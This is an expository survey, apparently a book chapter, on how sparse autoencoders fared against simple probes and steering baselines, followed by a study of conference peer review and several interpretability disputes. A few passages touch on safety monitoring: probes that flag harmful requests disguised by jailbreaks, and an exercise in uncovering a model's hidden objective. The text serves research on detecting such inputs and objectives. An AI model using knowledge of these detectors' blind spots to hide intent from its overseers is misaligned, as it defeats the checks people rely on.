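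Until then such comparisons had been rare. When Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), they knew of only two earlier studies, both from 2024, in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger tested open SAEs for GPT-2 small and found that the latents were worse than the model's neurons at separating facts about geography. Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy tried to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons by holding related latents at a fixed value, but simpler methods worked better.

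### How one latent absorbs part of another

Feature absorption, which Matryoshka SAEs were later designed to reduce, could explain some of these failures. Chanin and colleagues described it in September 2024 in *A Is for Absorption*. They studied spelling because a word's first letter is easy to check. A latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" fired on most such words but did not fire on a few, such as "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead.

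The sparsity penalty shows how much training gains from this. Suppose that the activation for most words beginning with S contains a direction s, and that the activation for "short" contains both s and a direction w for the word itself. The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. With one latent for each direction, both fire at strength 1 on "short". The SAE could instead use a combined latent that writes (s + w)/√2 and fires at strength √2. The penalties are

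separate latents: λ(1 + 1) = 2λ
combined latent: λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ

Both options reconstruct the activation exactly, so training favors the combined latent. The latent for S must now be inactive on "short", or the SAE would add s twice. An encoder direction of s − w can achieve this, because it gives a score of 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".

The exceptions are hard to notice on a dashboard because every text it shows for the S latent does contain a word beginning with S. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive latent does not mean the information is absent. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm. A latent for harmful requests could miss one kind of harmful request because that kind has its own latent.

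### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and Engels, both at MIT, ran the broadest comparison while working with Nanda in the MATS program. They used probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. They expected SAEs to help most when good training data were scarce. If a few latents already matched the relevant concepts, a probe on those latents should need fewer examples and pick up fewer accidental patterns.

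They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, including one on whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Most of the work used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope dictionaries, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They built each SAE probe by fitting a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. As baselines, they applied five standard methods to the original activations. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

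With 113 datasets and many methods, an SAE probe will sometimes score best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each dataset on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this with only the baselines, then again with SAE probes added, to measure what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was the best method on validation data for 14 of the datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also did not help on average when training examples were scarce (as few as two) or when classes were very unequal.

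The validation data was misleading in two other conditions, so the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the test texts into French, the latent did not fire on the French phrase, and its AUC fell to 0.64.

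These results seemed to contradict an October 2024 note in which Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Anthropic had used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni's team had used only the last token. When the team adopted Anthropic's approach, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

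But Anthropic had treated its baseline the same way, taking the highest value of each number in the activation. This works poorly because, unlike a latent, a single number is unlikely to mean anything by itself. Kantamneni's team replaced the baseline with one that learns which tokens to look at:

score = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t), where a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ_s exp(q · x_s)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, v is the direction the probe detects, and q determines how much each token counts. If two tokens have values of 2 and 0 for q · x_t, they get weights of 88% and 12%. When this baseline was included, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Anthropic had not released its dataset, so the team could not tell whether that dataset was one of the exceptions.

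In the LessWrong post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the first authors, signing as Subhash and Josh, wrote that their new results were "substantially more negative" than the preliminary ones they had posted a few months before the paper. Several times, a promising result for SAEs had disappeared when they worked harder on the baseline. For example, SAEs had seemed to win on noisy datasets, but only because the authors had picked the best method by its test score.

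SAEs did help them find faults in the datasets. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabeled. In a dataset of human and AI writing, they used a punctuation latent to find that the AI texts more often ended in a period. Ordinary probes could also expose both problems, but Subhash and Josh found it much easier with SAEs because Neuronpedia already had the dashboards they needed. The grammar latent also did much better than an ordinary probe on the mislabeled sentences, though the team took the correct labels from a vote of three language models.

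A commenter doubted that even a perfect SAE would do well on this test. The team had used the same layer for every task, chosen because the baselines did best there. A model may not represent a given concept in a few directions at that layer, or at any layer. In that case, a probe on the whole activation can still combine many weak clues. Someone replied, agreeing that the choice of layer somewhat favored the baselines but doubting that it made much difference. They also agreed that the results matter little to someone who only wants to discover features.

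### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In an April 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on them. It released Gemma Scope that summer. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced in a forum post that the team was giving basic SAE research a lower priority. Seven of the post's eight authors had also co-authored Gemma Scope.

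The team had looked for a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and on which SAEs might have an advantage. It chose detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. To make the task harder, the researchers also turned harmful requests into harmless ones, for instance by asking the model only to count the words. They trained probes on 4,046 examples with four jailbreaks and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources, with two jailbreaks and two harmless alterations that were not in the training data.

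An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they also did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but were noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suspected that the SAEs, which they had trained on ordinary text, lacked concepts specific to chat, so they trained them further on conversations. This closed only about half of the gap.

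They also trained linear probes on the activations that the SAEs reconstructed. These probes had an AUC about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar examples, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones (0.039 after the extra training). The SAEs had therefore discarded some information that helps a probe generalize.

However, SAEs had improved the ordinary probe's results. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences, which a linear probe would presumably have learned as shortcuts. They thought they could have found the problem without SAEs given more time, since Kantamneni's team had done so.

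In the post, the researchers found their results on one task disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify the change. They also cited comparisons by Kantamneni's team, Farrell's team and a group at Stanford, along with faults such as absorption. The few clear successes for SAEs seemed niche or contrived to them. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but did not want everyone to stop working on them. They planned to keep SAEs as one tool among several, and the company later trained Gemma Scope 2.

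In the comments, Marks, by then at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not test whether SAEs break activations down well. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalize better, because there was no strong reason to expect that using few concepts would make a classifier more robust. Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the latents and decide which ones a probe may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had based its change of direction on all the evidence together. The team member added that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs, because either harmful intent was not one of the model's own concepts or the SAE had failed to find it.

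Another commenter suggested a way to separate those two possibilities. The model may have a concept close to harmful intent but not identical to what the datasets measure, in which case researchers should use the latents to predict something the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request. Smith's team accepted part of this criticism in the post itself, saying it had become less sure whether even the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe here.

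### Steering and the choice of latents

The Stanford comparison was about steering, which means changing a model's activations so that the model writes about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took lists of 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, covering two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Seven of its eight authors were at Stanford, and the eighth, Geiger, had co-written the 2024 study of geographical facts.

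Most of the methods add a direction d to the activation with some strength α:

x′ = x + α d

For an SAE, d is the direction of the latent whose label matches the concept. The simplest alternative is to set d to the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. The team also tested fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, and prompting, in which another language model writes an instruction to include the concept.

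A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

so an answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. For each concept, the team chose the best strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half. It also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concept in a text. The table gives some of the average results.

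| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

SAEs did badly, but so did most of the methods that add a single direction. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. Using labeled texts to choose the SAE latent, instead of relying on the latent's own label, made detection much better and steering slightly worse. So a latent that fires on a concept isn't necessarily good for producing it.

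In the thread where Marks objected to DeepMind's experiment, another commenter recalled finding part of this in 2023: probe directions classify well but are useless for steering, while a difference of averages works well for both. The result had appeared in a LessWrong post and in one figure of a later paper, and the commenter thought it deserved more attention.

Wu and colleagues blamed the SAEs' poor scores partly on Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which often described particular words instead of more abstract concepts. Their benchmark therefore tested the SAEs and the labels together, and the replies focused on how to choose and label latents.

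Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separated latents that detect something in the input from latents that affect the output. They first listed the 20 tokens that a latent's direction should promote. Then they strongly activated the latent while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and took the highest-ranked of those tokens. With probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, that token has the value

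P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is how much this value rises when the latent is active. A latent for "hair" scored 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair. A latent that fired on the word "primary" scored almost zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as though it were continuing from "primary".

Arad's team then reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, leaving out latents with low output scores. They reported that this made SAEs two to three times better at steering, but their own table shows that much of the improvement came from something else.

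| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 31, three quarters of the increase came from the rerun, before the team had removed any latents. Arad and colleagues suggest that they drew different instructions, because Stanford had not released its sample, or that the language model's ratings are unstable. Either would also make it unsafe to compare the new SAE scores with the old scores for other methods. The filter also drops the concepts whose latents are weak, while the other methods' averages include every concept. (The paper says that SAEs reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. That is their score relative to LoRA's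 0.602, and relative to ReFT-r1 it is 86.7%.)

A year later, in *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched each tag with latents that fired often in posts with that tag and seldom in others, and kept the 50 best pairs per forum. For several forums, steering did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. The method also worked on a layer they had not used to tune it.

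Prompting scored higher with the new labels too, so the tags were probably easier concepts than those in AxBench. The LoRA score came from the older and possibly harder list. The procedure also keeps only concepts for which the dictionary has a good latent. It therefore shows that some latents steer well, but not that a user could find one for a concept chosen in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for checking labels than in a finished product.

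In August 2026, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* confirmed that the latents with the highest statistical scores are often not the best for steering. It suggested adding latents that point in a similar direction to an ordinary probe. However, a user who already has labeled data and a trained probe has less need for an unsupervised dictionary.

### From single failures to SAEBench

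SAEBench combined many of these tests. The unlearning test came from the study by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, and the absorption test from the work of Chanin and colleagues. SCR and TPP came from a method by Marks and colleagues for removing gender bias from a classifier. Chanin, Farrell, Lau, Conmy, Marks and Nanda all co-authored the benchmark.

The absorption test again uses first letters. It trains an ordinary probe to recognize, for example, words that begin with S, and finds the latents that do this best. It then checks whether, on words that the probe recognizes but those latents miss, some other latent supplies the missing direction. Absorption was a puzzling observation about one dictionary, and this test lets anyone measure it in others.

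Karvonen and colleagues released more than 200 dictionaries of eight types along with the tests. They found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. Researchers who looked only at the traditional scores would have rejected Matryoshka SAEs, for example, even though they did better on absorption. Kantamneni's team used dictionaries from this collection to test whether newer types made better probes, and found a slight improvement that was not statistically significant.

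The 113 datasets later became part of SAEBench, as the test that Chanin rated most reliable in the audit of 2026. Chanin also worked out how large a difference between two dictionaries has to be before it means anything. If repeated evaluations of one dictionary have a standard deviation of s, two single scores should differ by at least

Δ = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

where 2.78 is the usual statistical factor for five repetitions and a 95% confidence level. For the test with 113 datasets, using five latents, s was 0.002 and Δ was 0.008. For TPP with 50 latents removed, Δ was 0.083, almost as large as the average score itself.

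Developers usually want to choose between similar dictionaries, and even the better tests were unreliable for this. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, including SCR at its standard setting, a different version scored best for each seed. The measures' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.08 for these versions, compared with 0.44 for four very different SAEs. Somebody who trained each version once and picked the best scorer would have chosen mostly by chance.

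Chanin did not audit the absorption test because it is meant to detect one particular fault, not to measure overall quality. The evidence that absorption happens, and that Matryoshka SAEs reduce it, therefore doesn't depend on the scores that failed the audit.

Smith's team had found a different problem with readability scores, which are usually a plain average over latents. Suppose that 990 latents in a dictionary each fire on 0.01% of tokens and have perfect labels, while 10 latents fire on half of all tokens and make no sense. The average score is 0.99. But a person who looks at the latents active on a typical token will see almost nothing but the senseless ones. Weighting each latent by how often it fires gives

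(990 × 0.0001 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 × 0) / (990 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.02

The team recommended reporting both averages.

### Why the studies disagree

Peng and colleagues argued in *Position* (2025) that the negative results all concerned one kind of task, in which the researcher names a concept and the method has to detect it (probing) or produce it (steering). SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows the concept beforehand, for example when a hospital wants to find out what in its records predicts an illness, or an auditor wants to know what biases a model. They surveyed the positive results and found that most came from this second kind of task.

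Smith's and Kantamneni's teams used SAEs to find faults in datasets, which fits this argument. But discovery needs baselines too, and some have already done well. Kantamneni's team could find the same faults with ordinary probes. Marks mentioned an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective, and searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs.

Marks also thought that only about 35% of interpretability's value comes from discovery, and that a larger part would come from controlling a known concept when no data can isolate it. In the gender bias work, Marks and colleagues had removed the bias without any texts labeled for gender. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it seemed, but still expected the approach to matter where no such shortcut exists.

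In October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg examined the disagreements in their survey, some of which are not real disagreements. For example, one group improved search across languages by removing latents that identify the language of a text, while another tried to strengthen such latents to make a model answer in a particular language. The groups treated these latents in opposite ways because language information interfered with the first task but was needed for the second.

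In other cases the baseline matters. Jack Gallifant and colleagues reported that SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones, but the ordinary ones used only the last token. Kantamneni's team showed how much a stronger baseline can reduce such an advantage. The survey does not attribute the whole disagreement to the baselines, because the studies also differed in their data and how they chose latents. Small choices can also have large effects. In one study of sentiment, an intervention raised the accuracy score by 37 points with one prompt wording and by 3 with another.

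The survey makes a similar caveat about a test of steering between languages, in which a difference of averages scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. To find the cause, researchers would have to combine several dictionaries with several ways of choosing latents and give every method the same labels and tuning. Until then, the survey advises people with a known target to start with a well-tuned probe, and to consider an SAE when they want to explore or ask many questions about the same model.

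### Who ran the tests, and with what

The table traces six of these works from their first appearance to formal publication.

| Work | First appearance | Main affiliations | Open material used | Formal publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | September 2024, arXiv | University College London and others | Gemma Scope | NeurIPS, December 2025 | 15 months |
| SAEBench | December 2024, project website | Decode Research and others | Gemma Scope, own open dictionaries | ICML, July 2025 | 7 months |
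| Wu and colleagues | January 2025, arXiv | Stanford | Gemma Scope, Neuronpedia labels | ICML, July 2025 | 6 months |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | forum post, then arXiv in February 2025 | MIT, MATS | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, SAEBench dictionaries | ICML, July 2025 | 5 months after arXiv |
| Smith and colleagues | March 2025, forum post | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope, public harmful requests | none | – |
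| Arad and colleagues | May 2025, arXiv | Technion, Northeastern | Gemma Scope, Neuronpedia | EMNLP, November 2025 | 6 months |

Many of the same people used both forums and academic venues. Kantamneni and Engels posted preliminary results, wrote a conference paper and then discussed it on LessWrong. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both that paper and the DeepMind post. Chanin described absorption, helped build SAEBench and then showed that two of its scores were unreliable. Even the Stanford team, the closest to outsiders, thanked Nanda for suggestions on choosing latents.

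Nanda's expectation that the community would test its own methods therefore proved fairly accurate, but the tests came late. More than a year passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and the first broad comparisons on practical tasks, and by then laboratories had trained dictionaries with millions of latents. Casper had asked for this kind of comparison in 2023. The most damaging result on steering also came from an academic group that had a competing method and so had more reason than SAE researchers to look for strong alternatives.

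When Smith's team changed direction in March 2025, it cited the Stanford and MIT papers as preprints. ICML did not publish either paper until four months later, too late to affect the main decision, as with the early replications.

The outside tests depended on open SAE dictionaries. The Stanford team trained no SAEs, and Arad's team and Jørgensen and Hansen did not need to either. Google DeepMind could have run its experiment without releasing anything, but then others could not have tried different labels or latents on the same dictionaries. Anthropic's result on biology-related misuse was harder to check because the dataset was private.

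The studies' reliance on Gemma Scope also makes their evidence narrower than the number of papers suggests. The Stanford team chose Gemma 2 because dictionaries already existed for it, and the replies had to use the same models to be comparable. A weakness specific to Gemma Scope could therefore have lowered the scores in nearly all of these studies. Kantamneni's team checked for this by repeating its main experiments on Llama with dictionaries from Fudan University, and SAE probes gave no consistent advantage there either. Nobody has repeated the steering comparison as thoroughly on another family of models.

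## What peer review catches and what it misses

Conference reviews came too late to affect who adopted sparse dictionaries, but they could still have made the published results more reliable. How much they helped depends on what reviewers look at, how much time they have, and whether two sets of reviewers would reach the same verdict.

### How a conference checks a paper

NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning conferences. Under its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors submit anonymized papers with up to nine pages of main text. They can add appendices, code and data, but reviewers don't have to read these. Several reviewers score each paper, and an area chair, a researcher who oversees a group of submissions, makes sure the reviewers do their work.

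The authors then see the reviews and can answer each one in up to 10,000 characters. They may describe new results, but they cannot upload a revised paper. The reviewers and the area chair discuss the answers, and the area chair and a more senior chair then decide whether to accept the paper.

NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, without the reviewers' names. Researchers whose paper is rejected can choose whether to make it public. As a result, many reviews that stopped a flawed paper stay private, and the public record may make reviewers look less useful than they are.

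Peer review is only partly anonymous. Authors may post a version with their names on it before or during review, and NeurIPS just tells reviewers not to look for it. Interpretability researchers announce results on forums, so a reviewer who knows the subject will often have seen the work already.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes a program that NeurIPS introduced in 2019 to make papers easier to reproduce. The program included a code policy, a challenge to reproduce papers, and a checklist. In the 2026 checklist, NeurIPS does not require code but asks for "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which can be a clear description of an algorithm or access to a closed model for registered users. Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. The checklist makes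 a later reproduction more likely to succeed, but authors fill it in themselves, and nobody has to test their answers by running anything.

### The same paper before two committees

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. They had divided the reviewers at random, and they accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Of the 170 papers, 166 completed the process. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results:

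| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees that each accepted 23.5% of papers at random would have disagreed on 36%. The second committee accepted 51% of the papers that the first had accepted and 18% of those it had rejected. Acceptance therefore carried some information, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different with other reviewers.

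To find out why, Cortes and Lawrence split the score that reviewer j gave paper i into three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

Here f_i is the quality that all reviewers see in paper i, b_j is how generous reviewer j is in general, and ε_ij is reviewer j's personal opinion of paper i. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the chairs had corrected for generosity, shared judgment and personal opinion each made up about half of the variation in scores.

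This model implies a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, between two individual reviewers' scores. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the 0.55 they observed between the committees' average scores. But if reviewers' opinions are independent, averages over three reviewers should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, so the committees agreed less than the model predicts. A simulation by Cortes and Lawrence also predicted more agreement than they observed, with a second committee keeping just over 60% of the accepted papers instead of 50%. With only about 40 accepted papers per committee, that difference could be chance.

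Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers had no significant correlation with how often other researchers had cited them. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. But citations measure influence, and a wrong result can be influential. Cortes and Lawrence also warned against treating agreement as correctness, since two committees would agree perfectly if both judged papers by the number of references.

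NeurIPS repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, when the conference was about five times as large. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half of the accepted list would again have changed. In some cases, only one of the two committees noticed a flaw. Decisions had become neither clearly more arbitrary nor more consistent as the conference grew.

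### More submissions and reviews written by AI

ICML received 24,661 papers in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and had 17,886 reviewers. If each paper gets three reviews, that is about four per reviewer. Many reviewers now use AI to keep up. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a rule that banned AI or one that allowed it for understanding a paper and polishing text but not for judging the work.

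Acceptance rates were almost the same under the two rules, at 27.0% and 26.5%. But in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted using it in a way that rule prohibited. The experiment therefore compared the two rules rather than reviews with and without AI. It also did not measure whether reviewers found errors.

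ICML enforced the ban in some cases. It marked the PDFs in a way that revealed when a reviewer had given one to an AI system, and rejected the offending reviewers' own submissions regardless of their content. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports 497 such rejections, about 2% of all submissions.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for its 2026 conference if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, estimated that AI had written 15,899 of the reviews entirely. Emi's company sells the detector used for the estimate. The detector labeled no 2022 review as fully AI-generated, which is reassuring, but Kim and colleagues cite a study in which several detectors often mistook human reviews polished by AI for AI-written ones. Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement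 gave higher scores. If so, some reviewers probably took their judgment from the AI as well as their wording.

Less evidence exists on how often reviewers find technical mistakes, and it is discouraging. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. GPT-4 could find some of these flaws.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 published papers. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. At NeurIPS the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and the rise remained when the team limited the check to the first ten pages. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. When they inserted 90 mistakes into their own papers, the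 system found 60%. If both rates hold for the whole sample, the true average is about

4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 ≈ 6.4 mistakes per paper

Most of these mistakes are minor, such as a wrong cross-reference. But in 31% of NeurIPS papers and 24% of ICLR papers, the system flagged at least one mistake that might change how a reader interprets the results. AI systems have improved much since GPT-5, so authors and conferences could now find many such mistakes cheaply before publication. A metric that measures the wrong thing is harder to catch this way, because nothing in the paper contradicts it.

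### Correcting a paper after acceptance

The largest conferences have no editors who can attach a correction to a paper or force its authors to retract it. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication for ethical violations, but not for honest mistakes. In *Position*, Schaeffer's team gives several examples of the consequences. One is an OpenAI paper with a formula for how much a model's behavior changes when someone always picks the best of n answers. Other studies relied on the formula for years before researchers showed that it gives only an upper bound. Schaeffer's team knew of no attempt to check whether the correction changes those studies' results.

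ICLR lets anyone comment publicly on a submission, but Schaeffer's team thinks that few people see these comments and that they carry little weight. Even a reviewed rebuttal may reach few readers. The online journal *Distill* published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. The critique has 2% as many citations as the paper.

Researchers can publish replications through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. In its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, NeurIPS made the challenge an official track for 2026 and welcomed both successful and failed replications. Authors must first get their paper accepted by TMLR, a journal that takes submissions all year, and the challenge's committee then checks only that the paper fits the challenge. Reviewers get more time than they would at a conference, and authors can still present their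 work at NeurIPS.

But the track covers only claims that appeared in leading conferences and journals from 2025 onwards. Replications of *Towards Monosemanticity* or Anthropic's crosscoder note would not qualify, although many reviewed papers build on those two works.

### Two explanations of one small network

Reviewed papers can also contradict each other, as in the dispute about group operations that Lan and colleagues use to argue for permanent review. A group is a set of actions that can be undone and combined, where combining two always gives another action in the set. For example, the six ways of rearranging three objects form a small group. Researchers give a network two rearrangements, a and b, and train it to name the single rearrangement, written ab, that has the same effect as doing b and then a. The studies used larger groups, including the 120 rearrangements of five objects.

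In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda argued that the network represents each rearrangement g by a matrix ρ(g), and that it multiplies the matrices for a and b. It then compares the product with every possible answer c:

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is correct, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. For three objects, ρ can be the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect a triangle. The correct answer then scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and the other two score −1.

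Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and described a different algorithm. They found neurons that sort rearrangements into cosets, which are sets whose members share a property such as moving object 1 to the same position. To determine whether ab moves object 1 to position 2, the network only has to check where b puts object 1 and whether a moves whatever is there to position 2. Enough checks of this kind rule out every answer but one.

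The small group shows how both accounts could look right. The table compares each possible answer's matrix score with the number of objects it puts in the same position as ab does.

| Possible answer | Objects in the right position | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|
| the correct one | 3 | 2 |
| three of the wrong ones | 1 | 0 |
| the other two | 0 | −1 |

The matrix score is always one less than the number of objects in the right position, so a network that counted matching positions would rank the answers the same way as one that multiplied matrices. The weights can be ambiguous too, because a pattern based on cosets can also be written as a combination of matrix entries. A network's weights and scores can therefore fit the matrices without showing that it multiplies them.

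Wilson Wu and colleagues combined the two accounts in a paper at ICLR 2025. They found structure in the weights that neither earlier team had described, and they tested their explanation by turning it into a mathematical proof. A good enough explanation should make it possible to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every pair of inputs. Theirs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained on rearrangements of five objects, and computing the guarantee took about a third of the time needed to try every pair. The earlier explanations did not give a useful guarantee.

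All three papers passed review. A reviewer who checked every number in the first paper would probably have missed the problem, because the numbers fit both the paper's explanation and a rival one. Finding the problem took that rival explanation and a more demanding test, and the third paper appeared as a preprint about 20 months after the first.

### A forum post about Othello

A forum post corrected another reviewed result much faster. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board. To test whether the model kept track of the board anyway, they trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, while probes with an extra layer of neurons were wrong on 1.7%. The team concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly,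 and ICLR accepted the paper for its 2023 conference.

In March 2023, Nanda reported on the Alignment Forum that a linear probe works very well with different labels. The model predicts the moves of both players, so it is useful for it to represent whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc does and −1 if it does not, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The color of the disc is then

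color = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe that has only m and t to work with computes um + vt + w for some fixed numbers u, v and w. For black discs, m and t are either both 1 or both −1, and the two results add up to 2w. For white discs, one is 1 and the other −1, and the two results also add up to 2w. The probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, which is why it succeeded where the linear one failed.

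Li's team had measured its probes correctly but wrongly assumed that the model would represent discs by color. The team had released its model and code, which Nanda used. The correction came out before the conference took place, and it mattered for sparse dictionaries because they also assume that a network represents features as directions. Nanda later wrote a workshop paper on the result with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper.

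### A warning about patching, and a reply

Researchers often test whether a direction in a network represents a concept by copying the activation's component along that direction from one run to another. If v is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

x′ = x + (v · (x_source − x)) v

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda warned in November 2023 that copying part of an activation from one run to another can make the wrong direction look important. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, though later layers would respond if it changed. Copying either number from one run to another doesn't affect the output.

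Now take the direction halfway between them, v = (1, 1)/√2, and patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0). The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and its component along v is √2, so

x′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patch changes the second number to 1, which switches on a path that the network never uses on normal text. The output changes as a result, so the network appears to use the concept. Makelov's team found directions with this effect in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes sentences with a name.

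Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in January 2024. Wu and Geiger had both worked on a popular method for finding such directions, and both later worked on AxBench. The group argued that Makelov's definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions in GPT-2 to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions, but still thought the examples had helped the field.

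ICLR published the warning in 2024, but that did not settle the argument. The toy example is correct, and the disagreement is about how common such cases are and what to call them. Researchers can follow the practical advice without choosing a side. The advice is to split a direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then patch each separately.

### What acceptance added to papers on sparse dictionaries

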